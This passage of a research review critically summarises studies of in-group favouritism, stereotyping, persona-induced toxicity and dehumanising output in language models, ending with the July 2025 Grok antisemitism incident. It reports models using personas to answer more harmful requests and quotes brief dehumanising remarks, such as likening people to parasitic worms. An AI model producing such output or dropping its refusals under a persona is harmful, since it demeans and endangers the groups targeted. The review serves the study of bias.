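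In a second test, the researchers named the group. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2 openings such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The odds ratios were similar to those for the bare pronouns. Both openings in each pair refer to the same group, so the choice of group can't explain a difference between them. This suggests that the model writes more favourably about a group when it writes as a member than when it writes as an outsider. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and this version is tiny by current standards.

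Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the test to Mandarin in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, using ten Chinese models and 240 named groups. They report sentiment results by group for one base model, Qwen3-8B. Its odds ratios typically exceeded 1.4 for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but were near or below 1 for ethnic groups within China. A general tendency to use "we" for praise would probably affect all these groups similarly, so the variation suggests that the group itself also matters.

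Written Mandarin also makes the bare pronouns less ambiguous, because it has a separate character for "they" when the word refers to things. Liu and colleagues used the forms that refer to people. Nearly all of the ten models still favoured "we", but many of the odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. If 32 per cent of sentences about "them" were positive, a ratio of 1.2 would put the figure for "us" at only 36 per cent. The gap may be smaller than in English because the pronoun excludes things, but the models, language and prompts also differed. The base models again showed more derogation than the instruction-tuned ones.

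Mandarin also has a feminine "they", which English lacks. In several models, especially base models, sentences with this pronoun received higher toxicity scores than sentences with the default "they". The differences are small, and even between "we" and "they", scores usually differed by only 0.01 to 0.04.

The objection is therefore partly right. The bare-pronoun figures probably overstate anything like group bias, because they also reflect ordinary pronoun use. The tests with named groups reduce this problem, but they compare two viewpoints on one group, whereas the boys in Tajfel's experiments chose between their own group and another.

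### Newer models

Most of the models in Hu's study are now old. Prama and colleagues tested five newer ones in December 2025 and added OLMoE, a small open model, as a case study. The table shows the judge's average scores, from 0 to 100, for sentences the models wrote without a persona.

| Model | "We are" sentences | "They are" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
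| Grok-3.0 | 69.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2.0 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 |
| OLMoE | 20.0 | 12.7 |

The paper concludes that all five of the main models show in-group favouritism and that all except DeepSeek-3.1 show out-group derogation. The scores don't support that exception, because DeepSeek's 60.5 for "They are" sentences is almost the same as Grok's 60.4. GPT-4.1 is the outlier, with the most favouritism and the least derogation, but it was also grading its own sentences. The paper also says that favouritism generally exceeds derogation, which is true of all the models except Gemma and Llama.

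These scores are implausibly high. On the judge's scale, a claim that "they" are always undermining "our" progress gets 55. An average of 60 would mean that an ordinary sentence about "them" is more hostile than that, yet the same models' text associated "they" with words such as "lovely" and "gorgeous". The judge may have been too strict, or it may have treated any contrast between groups as bias. The scores are better evidence of differences between models than of how biased any of them is, and only OLMoE differs clearly from the rest on both measures.

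### Real conversations

Because few people ask a chatbot to complete "They are", Hu and colleagues also searched two public collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They found 25,395, about four-fifths of them written by models. In the published version, models' "We are" sentences had 80 per cent higher odds of being positive than their "They are" sentences, which had 57 per cent higher odds of being negative.

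The users were biased too. Their odds of writing a positive sentence were 86 per cent higher for "We are" than for "They are", a difference about as large as the models', but their odds of writing a negative one were 158 per cent higher for "They are". In the preprint's separate figures for each collection, users showed more derogation than models in both, while models showed more favouritism than users in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

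ChatGPT looks more biased in the WildChat conversations than in the experiment. The preprint reports an odds ratio for favouritism of 1.71 for the WildChat replies, which come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 1.04 for GPT-4 in the sentence-completion test. Hu and colleagues suggest that biased messages from users may influence the replies, or that the effect of a model's training to behave well may weaken over a long conversation. A simpler possible explanation is that people ask chatbots for adverts, speeches and stories, and the researchers took every matching sentence, whatever the task. Some of the "we" sentences were probably written in the voice of a company or a character, so the chats don't cleanly measure how models write without a role.

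The finding about users may not hold in other languages. In an exploratory analysis of the Chinese part of WildChat, Liu and colleagues found almost the reverse. Users' odds ratios were close to 1 for both biases, while ChatGPT's were about twice as high. Neither collection is a representative sample of chatbot users, so the evidence doesn't show whether people or models are generally more biased in conversation.

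### Stereotypes in stories

A model that treats "we" and "they" alike may still stereotype particular groups. Some researchers look for this with indirect tests that resemble the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect biases that people don't report. In one version, a model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. For each of two categories of words, researchers calculate the share that the model assigned in line with the stereotype. The score is the sum of the two shares minus 1. If a model assigns 9 of 10 science words to men and 8 of 10 arts words to women, its score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Random answers would average 0.

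Models that show little bias when asked directly have shown consistent stereotypes on this test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. As the title indicates, it finds that reasoning reduces the bias only in some cases.

Stories are closer to ordinary use. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 recent models for stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and one situation, such as a job interview. The models chose everything else. Three other models read each of the roughly 650,000 stories and recorded the character's age, religion, education and other attributes.

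The researchers looked for attributes that appeared together unusually often. They measured this by the lift:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the fact in the prompt and $b$ is an attribute that the model added. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, meaning that $b$ was at least twice as common in stories with $a$ as in the stories overall. For example, when the prompt specified a job in business, finance or law, 12 of the 23 models made the character Jewish disproportionately often, with a lift of 8.8. An attribute with a high lift can still be fairly rare. If 1 per cent of all the characters were Jewish, a lift of 8.8 would mean that about 9 per cent of the characters in these jobs were Jewish.

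Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in Britain to rate the pairs from 1 to 5, with about eight ratings per pair, and counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Of the 784 pairs found across all languages combined, 118 met this standard. The number of harmful pairs per model ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often and gave characters on low incomes little education.

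The last example shows a limit of the method, because income and education are related in real life and a model that links them may just be describing the world. Le Jeune and colleagues reply that a true pattern can still reinforce stigma when models repeat it across many stories. That is a reasonable argument for calling the pattern harmful, but it means the count does not measure how far models depart from the facts. The count also depends on what British raters find offensive, although the stories were in ten languages.

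Even so, the results show how much a standard test can miss. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, a Claude Opus model scores 99.7 per cent. In the story test, more capable models did no better than weaker ones and had a weak tendency to produce more harmful pairs. The models could often identify harmful pairs, as their harm ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, yet every model produced pairs that it rated as harmful. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful pairs, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

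These stories contain no "we", but the language of the prompt may partly take its place. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. Le Jeune and colleagues compared how often models stereotyped a group in languages where it is the majority and in those where it is a protected minority. The statistically significant differences mostly matched human in-group favouritism, with fewer harmful associations about the local majority and more about local minorities. Christians were an exception, since models stereotyped them more in the languages of mainly Christian societies. The researchers suggest that models tend to associate "Christian" in an English prompt with a particular stigmatised group, such as working-class immigrants from Latin America, rather than with the majority.

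## What changes when a model is given a group identity or a character?

A persona prompt can make a model ruder about everyone, or make it treat its character's own group better than other groups. Only unequal treatment of groups counts as intergroup bias, but the first large persona study measured rudeness.

### ChatGPT with 90 personas

Deshpande and colleagues gave 90 personas to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Sixty-nine were historical or public figures, such as politicians, dictators, journalists and athletes. Twelve were common names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a nasty person". The model made remarks about more than 120 subjects and, in a separate test, continued 2,000 sentence openings taken from the web.

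| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Share of requests answered | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

The study is best known for finding that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic, a comparison of "a bad person" with no persona. But most of the requests asked for something bad, and the researchers reported the worst of five samples, which tends to raise the scores of personas that rarely refuse. Without a persona, the model would have refused all five requests for about half of the subjects if each refusal was independent (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), whereas as "a bad person" it nearly always answered all five.

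The continuations avoid this problem because the model wrote only one for each opening. "A bad person" was still far more toxic than the default, but the dictators scored only 0.16, almost the same as the journalists. Much of the dictators' toxicity in the main test therefore seems to have depended on asking for something bad and picking the worst answer. Even when the request was neutral, asking only for a remark about a subject, more than 8 per cent of answers scored above 0.5.

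Deshpande and colleagues also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad". Its answers correlated at 0.7 with the toxicity of ChatGPT's remarks in that role, as one would expect from a model that plays characters according to their reputations. Political affiliation made little difference. Republican politicians scored 0.27 and Democratic ones 0.25, while conservative journalists scored 0.29 and liberal ones 0.30.

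Averaged over the personas, remarks about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 for toxicity and remarks about Africans 0.10, and remarks about men were more toxic than remarks about women, so the pattern isn't simply prejudice against minorities. The researchers suspect that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training penalised abuse of some groups more than abuse of others. Dictator personas were ruder about countries associated with colonial powers, although the requests didn't mention politics. The study doesn't compare what personas say about their own groups with what they say about others, so it can't show whether any persona favoured its own group.

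### The same personas in Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated much of this experiment in Chinese. They translated the personas, left out those that did not suit a Chinese setting, and collected more than 1.4 million remarks about 240 social groups from Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They reported the highest of up to three scores, so their figures are not comparable with those for ChatGPT, but they could compare each model with its own default:

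$$r = \frac{\text{toxicity with the persona}}{\text{toxicity without a persona}}$$

Qwen's median ratio was about 9.4 when it played "a hateful person" and was asked to say something toxic. DeepSeek's ratio exceeded 10 even on some milder requests when it played "a nasty person". Hunyuan's ratios mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3, even for the nastiest characters. Ernie had the highest ratio, more than 40, when it played "a dreadful person" and was asked to say something good about a group.

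Ernie's ratio is misleading because its default answers to that request scored close to zero. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2 is fortyfold, but most readers would not find a text that scores 0.2 offensive. They would notice a tenfold rise from 0.05 to 0.5 much more. In the regressions, which estimate the increase in points rather than as a ratio, DeepSeek appears to have changed the most. Playing an ancient dictator raised its toxicity by nearly 0.40, compared with about 0.135 for Qwen. The bare descriptions, most of which are negative, raised Ernie's score by a little over 0.2 and Hunyuan's by about 0.075.

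Giving a model the persona "a good person" left toxicity roughly unchanged in all four models, while "a normal person" raised it moderately. ChatGPT had shown a smaller difference in the same direction. A model's default assistant persona is more polite than the ordinary people in its training text, so some of the effect of assigning a different persona may come from removing that politeness rather than from adding a particular character.

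Most personas made Qwen and Ernie less likely to refuse requests, but several made DeepSeek more likely to. Hunyuan refused nearly half of the requests at first, which probably helps explain why personas had so little effect on its toxicity. Liu and colleagues also report that refusals became rarer when they repeated a request. Hunyuan's rate fell to just above 30 per cent after ten attempts. They sent each request with no record of the earlier ones, so earlier attempts can't have influenced later ones. The rate probably fell because they counted a prompt as refused only if the model refused it every time.

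When DeepSeek played "a nasty person", its most abusive remarks were about younger sisters (scoring 0.92) and middle-school pupils (0.86). Hunyuan's were about sons, and Qwen's were about rural people. Insults aimed at a character's own family suggest bad temper rather than defence of his group against outsiders.

### Personality traits

A character can also have a temperament but no stated group. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of people who score high or low on each of the six personality traits in the HEXACO framework: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. They gave these descriptions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models' answers to a standard 100-item questionnaire matched the personalities described.

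Agreeableness mattered most. The researchers had the models continue sentence openings known to provoke toxic text, and reported averages rather than the worst of several samples.

| Model | Low agreeableness | No persona | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

On more ordinary openings, even the disagreeable characters averaged only 0.05 to 0.15, so a bad-tempered persona does not make every sentence abusive.

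The three models also answered ambiguous questions from BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Each question describes two people from different groups without enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

$$S = (1-a)\left(\frac{2b}{n}-1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct answers, $n$ is the number of answers that pick one of the two people, and $b$ is the number of those that match the stereotype. If a model picks someone in 10 per cent of questions, and 80 per cent of those picks match the stereotype, its score is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent. A model scores zero if half of its wrong picks match the stereotype and half go against it.

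Low agreeableness raised the average score from 1.6 to 3.4 per cent in GPT-4o-mini, from 1.5 to 6.4 in Llama and from about zero to 1.9 in Qwen. High agreeableness lowered it in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen but not in Llama. These changes are small on a scale that runs to 100, but rude language can't explain them because the test is multiple-choice. The disagreeable character was slightly more prejudiced as well as ruder. Wang and colleagues point out that agreeable people also tend to show less prejudice and verbal aggression.

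Giving GPT-4o-mini a character low in honesty-humility raised the share of its sentences with clearly positive sentiment from 35 to 92 per cent on the ordinary openings, because the model played the insincere character as a flatterer. On the provocative openings, this character was less toxic than the default in all three models. A manipulative character would therefore look like an improvement if personas were judged only by sentiment and toxicity, but the researchers warn against using one to improve these measures.

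The models in all these experiments are now old. Researchers have tested current models with personas, but on other tasks. For example, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Fable 5.1 and three other Claude models gave numerical ratings as simulated survey respondents. Such ratings can't show whether a hostile persona still makes a model write abuse.

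### Conservative and liberal personas

Prama and colleagues instructed each model to consider itself a conservative or a liberal in US politics and to write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The table shows the average scores that GPT-4.1, again the judge, gave to the "They are" sentences.

| Model | No persona | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
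| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |
| OLMoE | 12.7 | 20.1 | 22.1 |

Both personas raised the score in every model, and the conservative one always raised it more. The gap between them ranged from 2 points in OLMoE to almost 19 in GPT-4.1.

Prama and colleagues also conclude that liberal personas show more solidarity with their own side. Llama's scores fit this well, at 92.2 for liberal "We are" sentences and 76.3 for conservative ones, but in Gemma the difference was only about 4 points. In OLMoE, the conservative persona scored higher, at 41.5, while the liberal persona scored 20.0, no higher than the model did without a persona.

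In a further test, the researchers told the models to aim their "They are" sentences at the opposing side. Hostility rose by an average of 9.1 per cent for liberal personas and 7.7 per cent for conservative ones. DeepSeek's rose by about a fifth or more, but GPT-4.1's and Llama's rose by less than 5 per cent. For GPT-4.1's conservative persona, that is a rise of at most 4 or 5 points from 87. Llama was already close to 100, so it had little room to rise.

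#### Identity or subject matter?

The rise from 45 to 87 may not be due only to giving GPT-4.1 a group to belong to, because the persona prompt also changed the subject. Without a persona, the models wrote about people decorating a room with seashells or about beautiful creatures with flowing manes, whereas with one they wrote about taxes, borders and civil rights. Any writer who switches to US politics from topics like these will probably find more to criticise, whether or not they take a side.

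The researchers' own analysis of word use supports this explanation. They represented each use of "they" as a vector based on the surrounding words, then measured the distances between the average vectors for each persona. The default average was 0.58 from the conservative average and 0.59 from the liberal one, but the conservative and liberal averages were only 0.13 apart. Adding politics therefore changed the models' use of the word far more than the choice of side did. A better test would have compared the partisan personas' scores with those of a neutral reporter writing about US politics. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many of GPT-4.1's 42 extra points come from group identity.

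This objection applies less to the gap between the two personas, since both wrote about politics. But that comparison has a different weakness, because "they" were not always opponents. In the sentences most typical of the liberal persona, "they" are advocating equality or trying to protect the environment, so they seem to be allies. In the most typical conservative sentences, "they" are promoting socialism or undermining religious freedom. A persona that often uses "they" for allies will score lower on hostility even if it is just as hostile to its opponents. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because Prama and colleagues report that the conservative persona remained 10.5 per cent more hostile overall in the test that named the opposing side.

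The judge may also have contributed to the gap. It gave 100 to a conservative sentence about "them" ruining the country with reckless spending, although the scale's example of a 100 is a call to eliminate a group. It gave 80 to a liberal sentence about "them" demonising immigrants and LGBTQ+ people. Reasonable people could disagree about which accusation is worse. These scores make it hard to rely much on a gap of a few points, although two sentences don't prove that the judge favoured one side.

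#### Comparison with people

The partisan gap is a difference in what these models write when given a conservative or a liberal label. No human partisans completed the same sentences, so the study didn't test whether the models portray either group accurately. The gap may therefore not exist between real conservatives and liberals.

Prama and colleagues consider the gap consistent with research suggesting that liberals are more tolerant of out-groups. They also cite *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues that found partisan bias among both liberals and conservatives. The meta-analysis concerned how people judge information that favours or harms their party, not how they express hostility, so it doesn't directly contradict the models' pattern. But it does make it unsafe to assume that a gap in model output reflects an equal gap between people. The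 models may instead have learned how each side describes the other, or how journalists describe both.

### Adopting the disfavoured side's identity

Opinions are easier to compare than free text because every persona can respond to the same statements. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), Dong, Chin and colleagues asked GPT-4o how strongly it agreed with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats, 100 times each. They converted the answers to a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). In some runs they first told the model that it was a Republican who wanted fewer government services, or a Democrat who wanted more.

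| Identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 | 3.96 in favour of Democratic statements |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 | 5.38 in favour of Democratic statements |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 | 1.44 in favour of Republican statements |

The researchers define both kinds of bias as a change from the default. If $\beta$ is the average agreement, then for a model with the Republican identity

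$$B_{\text{in}} = \beta_{\text{Rep}\mid\text{Rep identity}} - \beta_{\text{Rep}} = 0.90 - (-1.53) = 2.43$$

$$B_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{Dem}\mid\text{Rep identity}} - \beta_{\text{Dem}} = -0.54 - 2.43 = -2.97$$

When the model was given the Democratic identity, the in-group change was 0.41 and the out-group change was about −1.0. Dong and colleagues conclude that earlier work had neglected out-group bias, and that it is at least as strong as in-group favouritism.

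The limits of the scale explain most of this difference. GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements that the Democratic identity could raise its agreement by at most 0.57 points, while its agreement with the Republican statements could fall by 1.47. Both changes were about 70 per cent of the maximum possible. With the Republican identity, the increase in agreement with the Republican statements was about 54 per cent of the maximum possible, and the decrease in agreement with the Democratic statements was about 55 per cent.

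A person can also reject a party's typical opinions without disliking its members. One of the Republican statements, for example, says that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The identity prompt made such disagreement more likely by describing what the character believed about government. The party label alone and the description alone each produced the same pattern, but with much smaller effects.

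An earlier study from the same group has a similar problem. In *I Am Not Them* (2024), Dong, Zhunis and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 an individualist persona in English, German and French and a collectivist one in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On average, agreement with the opposing values fell three times as much as agreement with the persona's own values rose. But the prompt described a character who valued one set far more than the other, so a lower score for the other set mostly shows that the model followed the instruction. The prompt also did not mention another group.

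#### Does it reduce bias?

*Persona Setting Pitfall* claims that a model becomes more balanced when it adopts the identity of the side it normally disfavours. When GPT-4o adopted a Republican identity, the gap between the two sets of statements fell from 3.96 to 1.44. Telling it not to discriminate on political grounds only reduced the gap to 3.00, and reminding it to avoid bias only reduced it to 3.78.

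The gap shrank partly because GPT-4o's preference reversed. It shifted 5.4 points, from clearly favouring the Democratic statements to favouring the Republican ones by a smaller margin. The same shift in a model with a milder initial preference might leave it further from balance than before. The prompt also replaced one partisan identity with another, whereas psychologists usually use "perspective-taking" to mean imagining an outsider's situation while keeping one's own identity.

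A second experiment used statements that express hostile sexism against men or women. By default, GPT-4o disagreed with both kinds, but much more strongly with those against women (−2.58, compared with −1.06). When the researchers told it to suppose it was a man, the gap fell from 1.52 to 0.28. About 60 per cent of that reduction came from stronger disagreement with sexism against men, and the other 40 per cent came from weaker disagreement with sexism against women, which few people would want from a method of reducing bias. The instruction not to discriminate reduced the gap nearly as much, to 0.43.

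The original gap is also doubtful evidence of a preference for women. One of the statements against men is that most men in positions of power harass women, and one of those against women is that women are too easily offended. A respondent may think one of these is closer to the truth, regardless of how they feel about either sex. With a female identity, GPT-4o became more willing to accept the statements against men. But it also became slightly more willing to accept those against women, which in-group favouritism would not predict.

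### Predicting the feelings of outsiders

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) varied both the character's group and the group of the person it was judging, unlike the studies described so far. It used 6,050 short descriptions that people had written of events that made them feel an emotion, such as sadness after a series of job rejections. A model with an assigned identity was given each description and the writer's supposed group, and predicted how strong the emotion had been, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The identities covered four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions.

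Because the event stays the same, the subject matter can't explain a difference between groups. The researchers averaged the predictions for each pair of identities, then standardised these averages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The empathy gap, δ, is the average for pairs from the same group minus the average for pairs from different groups:

$$\delta = \overline{z}_{\text{same group}} - \overline{z}_{\text{different groups}}$$

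A positive gap means the model predicts stronger emotion when the character and the writer belong to the same group. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the identities 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time.

The gap was positive in most tests. Averaged across group types and prompt versions, it was 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. The largest model sometimes reversed the pattern, especially for religion, where it predicted stronger emotion in members of other faiths. Only Llama-3.1 was tested in two sizes, so this is weak evidence that larger models are generally less biased.

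The standardised figures don't show how large the gap is in points. Suppose a model predicts 60 for same-group pairs and 50 for different-group pairs, with equal numbers of each. The gap is 10 points and the standard deviation is 5, so the standardised gap is 2. A model that predicts 51 and 50 also has a standardised gap of 2, because its standard deviation is only 0.5, but no reader would notice a one-point difference. Hou and colleagues give the standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B, so its gaps can be converted back to points. With the simplest prompt, they are large, at about 27 points out of 100 for race and ethnicity and 29 for nationality.

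Stricter instructions to stay in character made the gap even larger. In one version, the gap for nationality in Llama-3.1-8B was 3.78, or about 74 points. A character slightly underestimating a foreigner's sadness would not easily explain a gap that large. The model may sometimes have reported how strongly its own character felt about the event instead of how strongly the writer felt. If so, the result would still show a lack of concern for outsiders, but not a mistaken belief about their feelings.

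Hou and colleagues chose the task because psychologists have found that people also perceive weaker emotion in members of other groups. Hou and colleagues did not give the same descriptions to people from each group, so they can't say whether the models exaggerate the human tendency. Predicting weaker emotion isn't necessarily hostile, since the twelve emotions include joy and pride as well as sadness and fear.

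Llama-3.1-8B's predictions also varied in ways that a general tendency to predict weaker emotions for outsiders would not explain. Among the nationalities, its prediction was lowest when a Palestinian character judged an Israeli's emotion, and it was also low when a Ukrainian judged a Russian's. White characters generally predicted the strongest emotions in other people and Black characters the weakest, while Asian writers received the lowest predictions from characters of all groups. The model seems to have learned about particular conflicts and stereotypes, and the persona prompt determined which of them affected its answer.

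## Do models produce dehumanising language, and what does it do to readers?

Llama-3.1-8B's personas predicted weaker emotion in outsiders, which comes close to denying that outsiders have fully human minds. But Hou and colleagues averaged the empathy gap over twelve emotions, some of which animals share, so it can't show whether the model withheld uniquely human emotions in particular, as infrahumanisation would require. Much of the research on hateful model output also measures something close to dehumanisation but not dehumanisation itself.

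### Dehumanising, demeaning and toxic text

Engelmann and colleagues treat hate speech as something a reader can observe in a text, and dehumanisation as the attitude behind some of it. A model playing a role may have no such attitude, so the practical test of its output is whether the words describe people as less than human.

Broad categories of harmful output tend to hide how much of it is dehumanising. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) sorts harmful output into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Stereotyping treats a group's members as alike and treats some trait as a sign of truly belonging to the group, so it can be flattering. Demeaning text lowers a group by setting it apart from others. Erasure ignores real differences, for example by denying that bisexuality exists. One of the paper's examples of demeaning text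 calls bisexual people "messed up", which is insulting but doesn't liken anyone to an animal or a machine. A comparison with vermin would probably go into the same category, so a count of demeaning sentences wouldn't show how many were dehumanising.

*Guardians and Offenders* (2025) surveys 372 studies of language models and harmful content. It uses labels such as "profanity and offensive language" and "hate speech and discrimination", which don't distinguish comparing people to parasites from an ordinary insult.

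Even very large experiments can measure stereotyping without measuring dehumanisation. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), four models wrote 100,800 debates in seven languages, and researchers recorded which group the model put in a "stereotyped" role. In debates about terrorism, Arabs had that role 89 to 100 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence of stereotyping, but a debater in a stereotyped role can still come across as fully human.

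Researchers have tools to count dehumanising language directly. *When People are Floods* (2025) uses language models to analyse dehumanising metaphors, but in people's writing about immigration, not in model output. Agarwal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write rubrics, one of which is meant for AI-generated text and lists dehumanisation separately from slurs and negative stereotypes. A judge model could use this rubric to report how often each occurs, but the rubric itself only defines them.

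### Evidence from model output

The clearest examples of vermin language come from older models that researchers deliberately provoked. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2023) trained word vectors only on hateful text generated by Google's PaLM 2, so the word associations reflect what the model wrote. The words closest to "Jews" included "parasitic", and the text about Jews contained words for vermin, filth and subhumans. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the same provocation. The experiment shows that PaLM 2 could produce this language, but not how often it did, and ordinary users would rarely have seen such text.

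*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 190,599 texts from the same collection, all written by Mistral 7B. The texts often attacked people with mental illnesses, although the researchers hadn't mentioned them. The researchers used a smaller model to check the texts for four components of stigma against each group: labelling, negative stereotyping, separation from others, and loss of status or discrimination. They then compared the first groups attacked in each series of texts with the groups under attack when mental illness first came up. On average, the share of groups subjected to status loss or discrimination was 70 percentage points higher among the later groups, and the share labelled was 47 points higher. The other two components rose by less than 3 points.

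Magu and colleagues describe the later texts as more dehumanising, but none of the four components measures whether a text denies anyone's humanity. Some of the printed examples call for people with a particular diagnosis to be killed, which is worse than most animal insults, but a writer can call for someone's death without describing them as less than human. The later texts also came from a more hostile stage of the experiment, so the increase may be due more to the stage than to mental illness.

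#### Comparisons in persona transcripts

In a study that measured toxicity, Deshpande and colleagues print six longer examples of ChatGPT's role-play remarks, with the target's name masked. Two use dehumanising language, comparing people with animals. Playing Mao Zedong, the model likened a country's wealthy class to parasitic worms living off its workers, and then to wolves in disguise. Playing Muhammad Ali, it compared members of a profession scrolling through social media to pigeons pecking at crumbs.

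Comparing people to worms is more serious than comparing them to pigeons, because it suggests they are disgusting and should be got rid of, while the pigeon comparison mocks a habit. A rule that counts every harmful animal comparison might include both, but a reader would probably find only the worm comparison dehumanising.

Other examples of dehumanising language contain no animal words, so a search for such words would miss them. Playing "a nasty person", the model called members of a racial group dirty, smelly and backward. The first two words express disgust, and "backward" denies the group the refinement that Haslam associates with being human. Playing "a bad person", it described a religion as brainwashing its followers, which denies them agency.

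The researchers picked these examples to illustrate toxic output, so they can't show how common such language is. They also show little about group loyalty. The Mao character attacks a class that the real Mao opposed, and a character based on the American commentator Andrew Breitbart presents a religion as a threat to "our" way of life. But the characters "a bad person" and "a nasty person" have no stated group of their own.

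#### Aggressive and submissive characters

*Stereotypically Yours* (Claire, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to apply Haslam's theory to role-play. It audits AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, using aggression as a measure of animalistic dehumanisation and submissiveness as a measure of mechanistic dehumanisation. The researchers created 300 personas by combining five racial groups, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B each answered two psychological questionnaires three times as each persona.

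The table shows average aggression scores, which can range from 29 to 145, after adjusting for gender, income and age.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Asian | 89.1 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| Black | 100.5 | 97.1 | 103.2 |
| Hispanic | 99.4 | 97.2 | 103.3 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 |

Ministral shows the largest racial gaps. Its Indigenous male personas scored 32.5 points higher than its White ones, or about 1.1 points per question on a five-point scale. But Ministral's gap is larger than the other models' mostly because its White personas scored unusually low. Indigenous personas scored similarly across all three models.

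The three models' results were more consistent for submissiveness. Asian men scored higher than White men in all three, by 5.9 points in GPT-5-nano, 11.8 in Ministral and 5.0 in Qwen. The questionnaire has 16 questions, so these gaps average about 0.3 to 0.7 points per question.

These results are good evidence of stereotyping but weak evidence of dehumanisation. One aggression question asks whether the respondent openly tells friends about disagreements, which is not particularly animal-like. One submissiveness question asks about doing what others expect despite not wanting to, which is not very machine-like, because it involves having wishes and giving them up. Low-income personas also scored higher than middle-income ones on both scales in all three models, which Claire and colleagues interpret as a general picture of low status.

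The personas were also describing themselves. Dehumanising an out-group would require a character from one group to describe members of another, and the audit included no such descriptions.

Questionnaires may also exaggerate the differences users would notice. In pilot sessions for a related interview study, participants acted out ordinary scenes with a companion, such as meeting at a party. Race made so little difference that the researchers switched to opening questions adapted from the questionnaires, such as whether the companion would use violence to protect its rights. The companion ran on GPT-5-nano, which had shown the fewest racial differences in aggression, so another model might have shown more difference.

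### Deployed chatbots and characters

#### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update containing old code that made Grok "susceptible" to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologises For Grok's Horrific Anti-Semitic Slurs* (2025) adds that the code contained problematic instructions.

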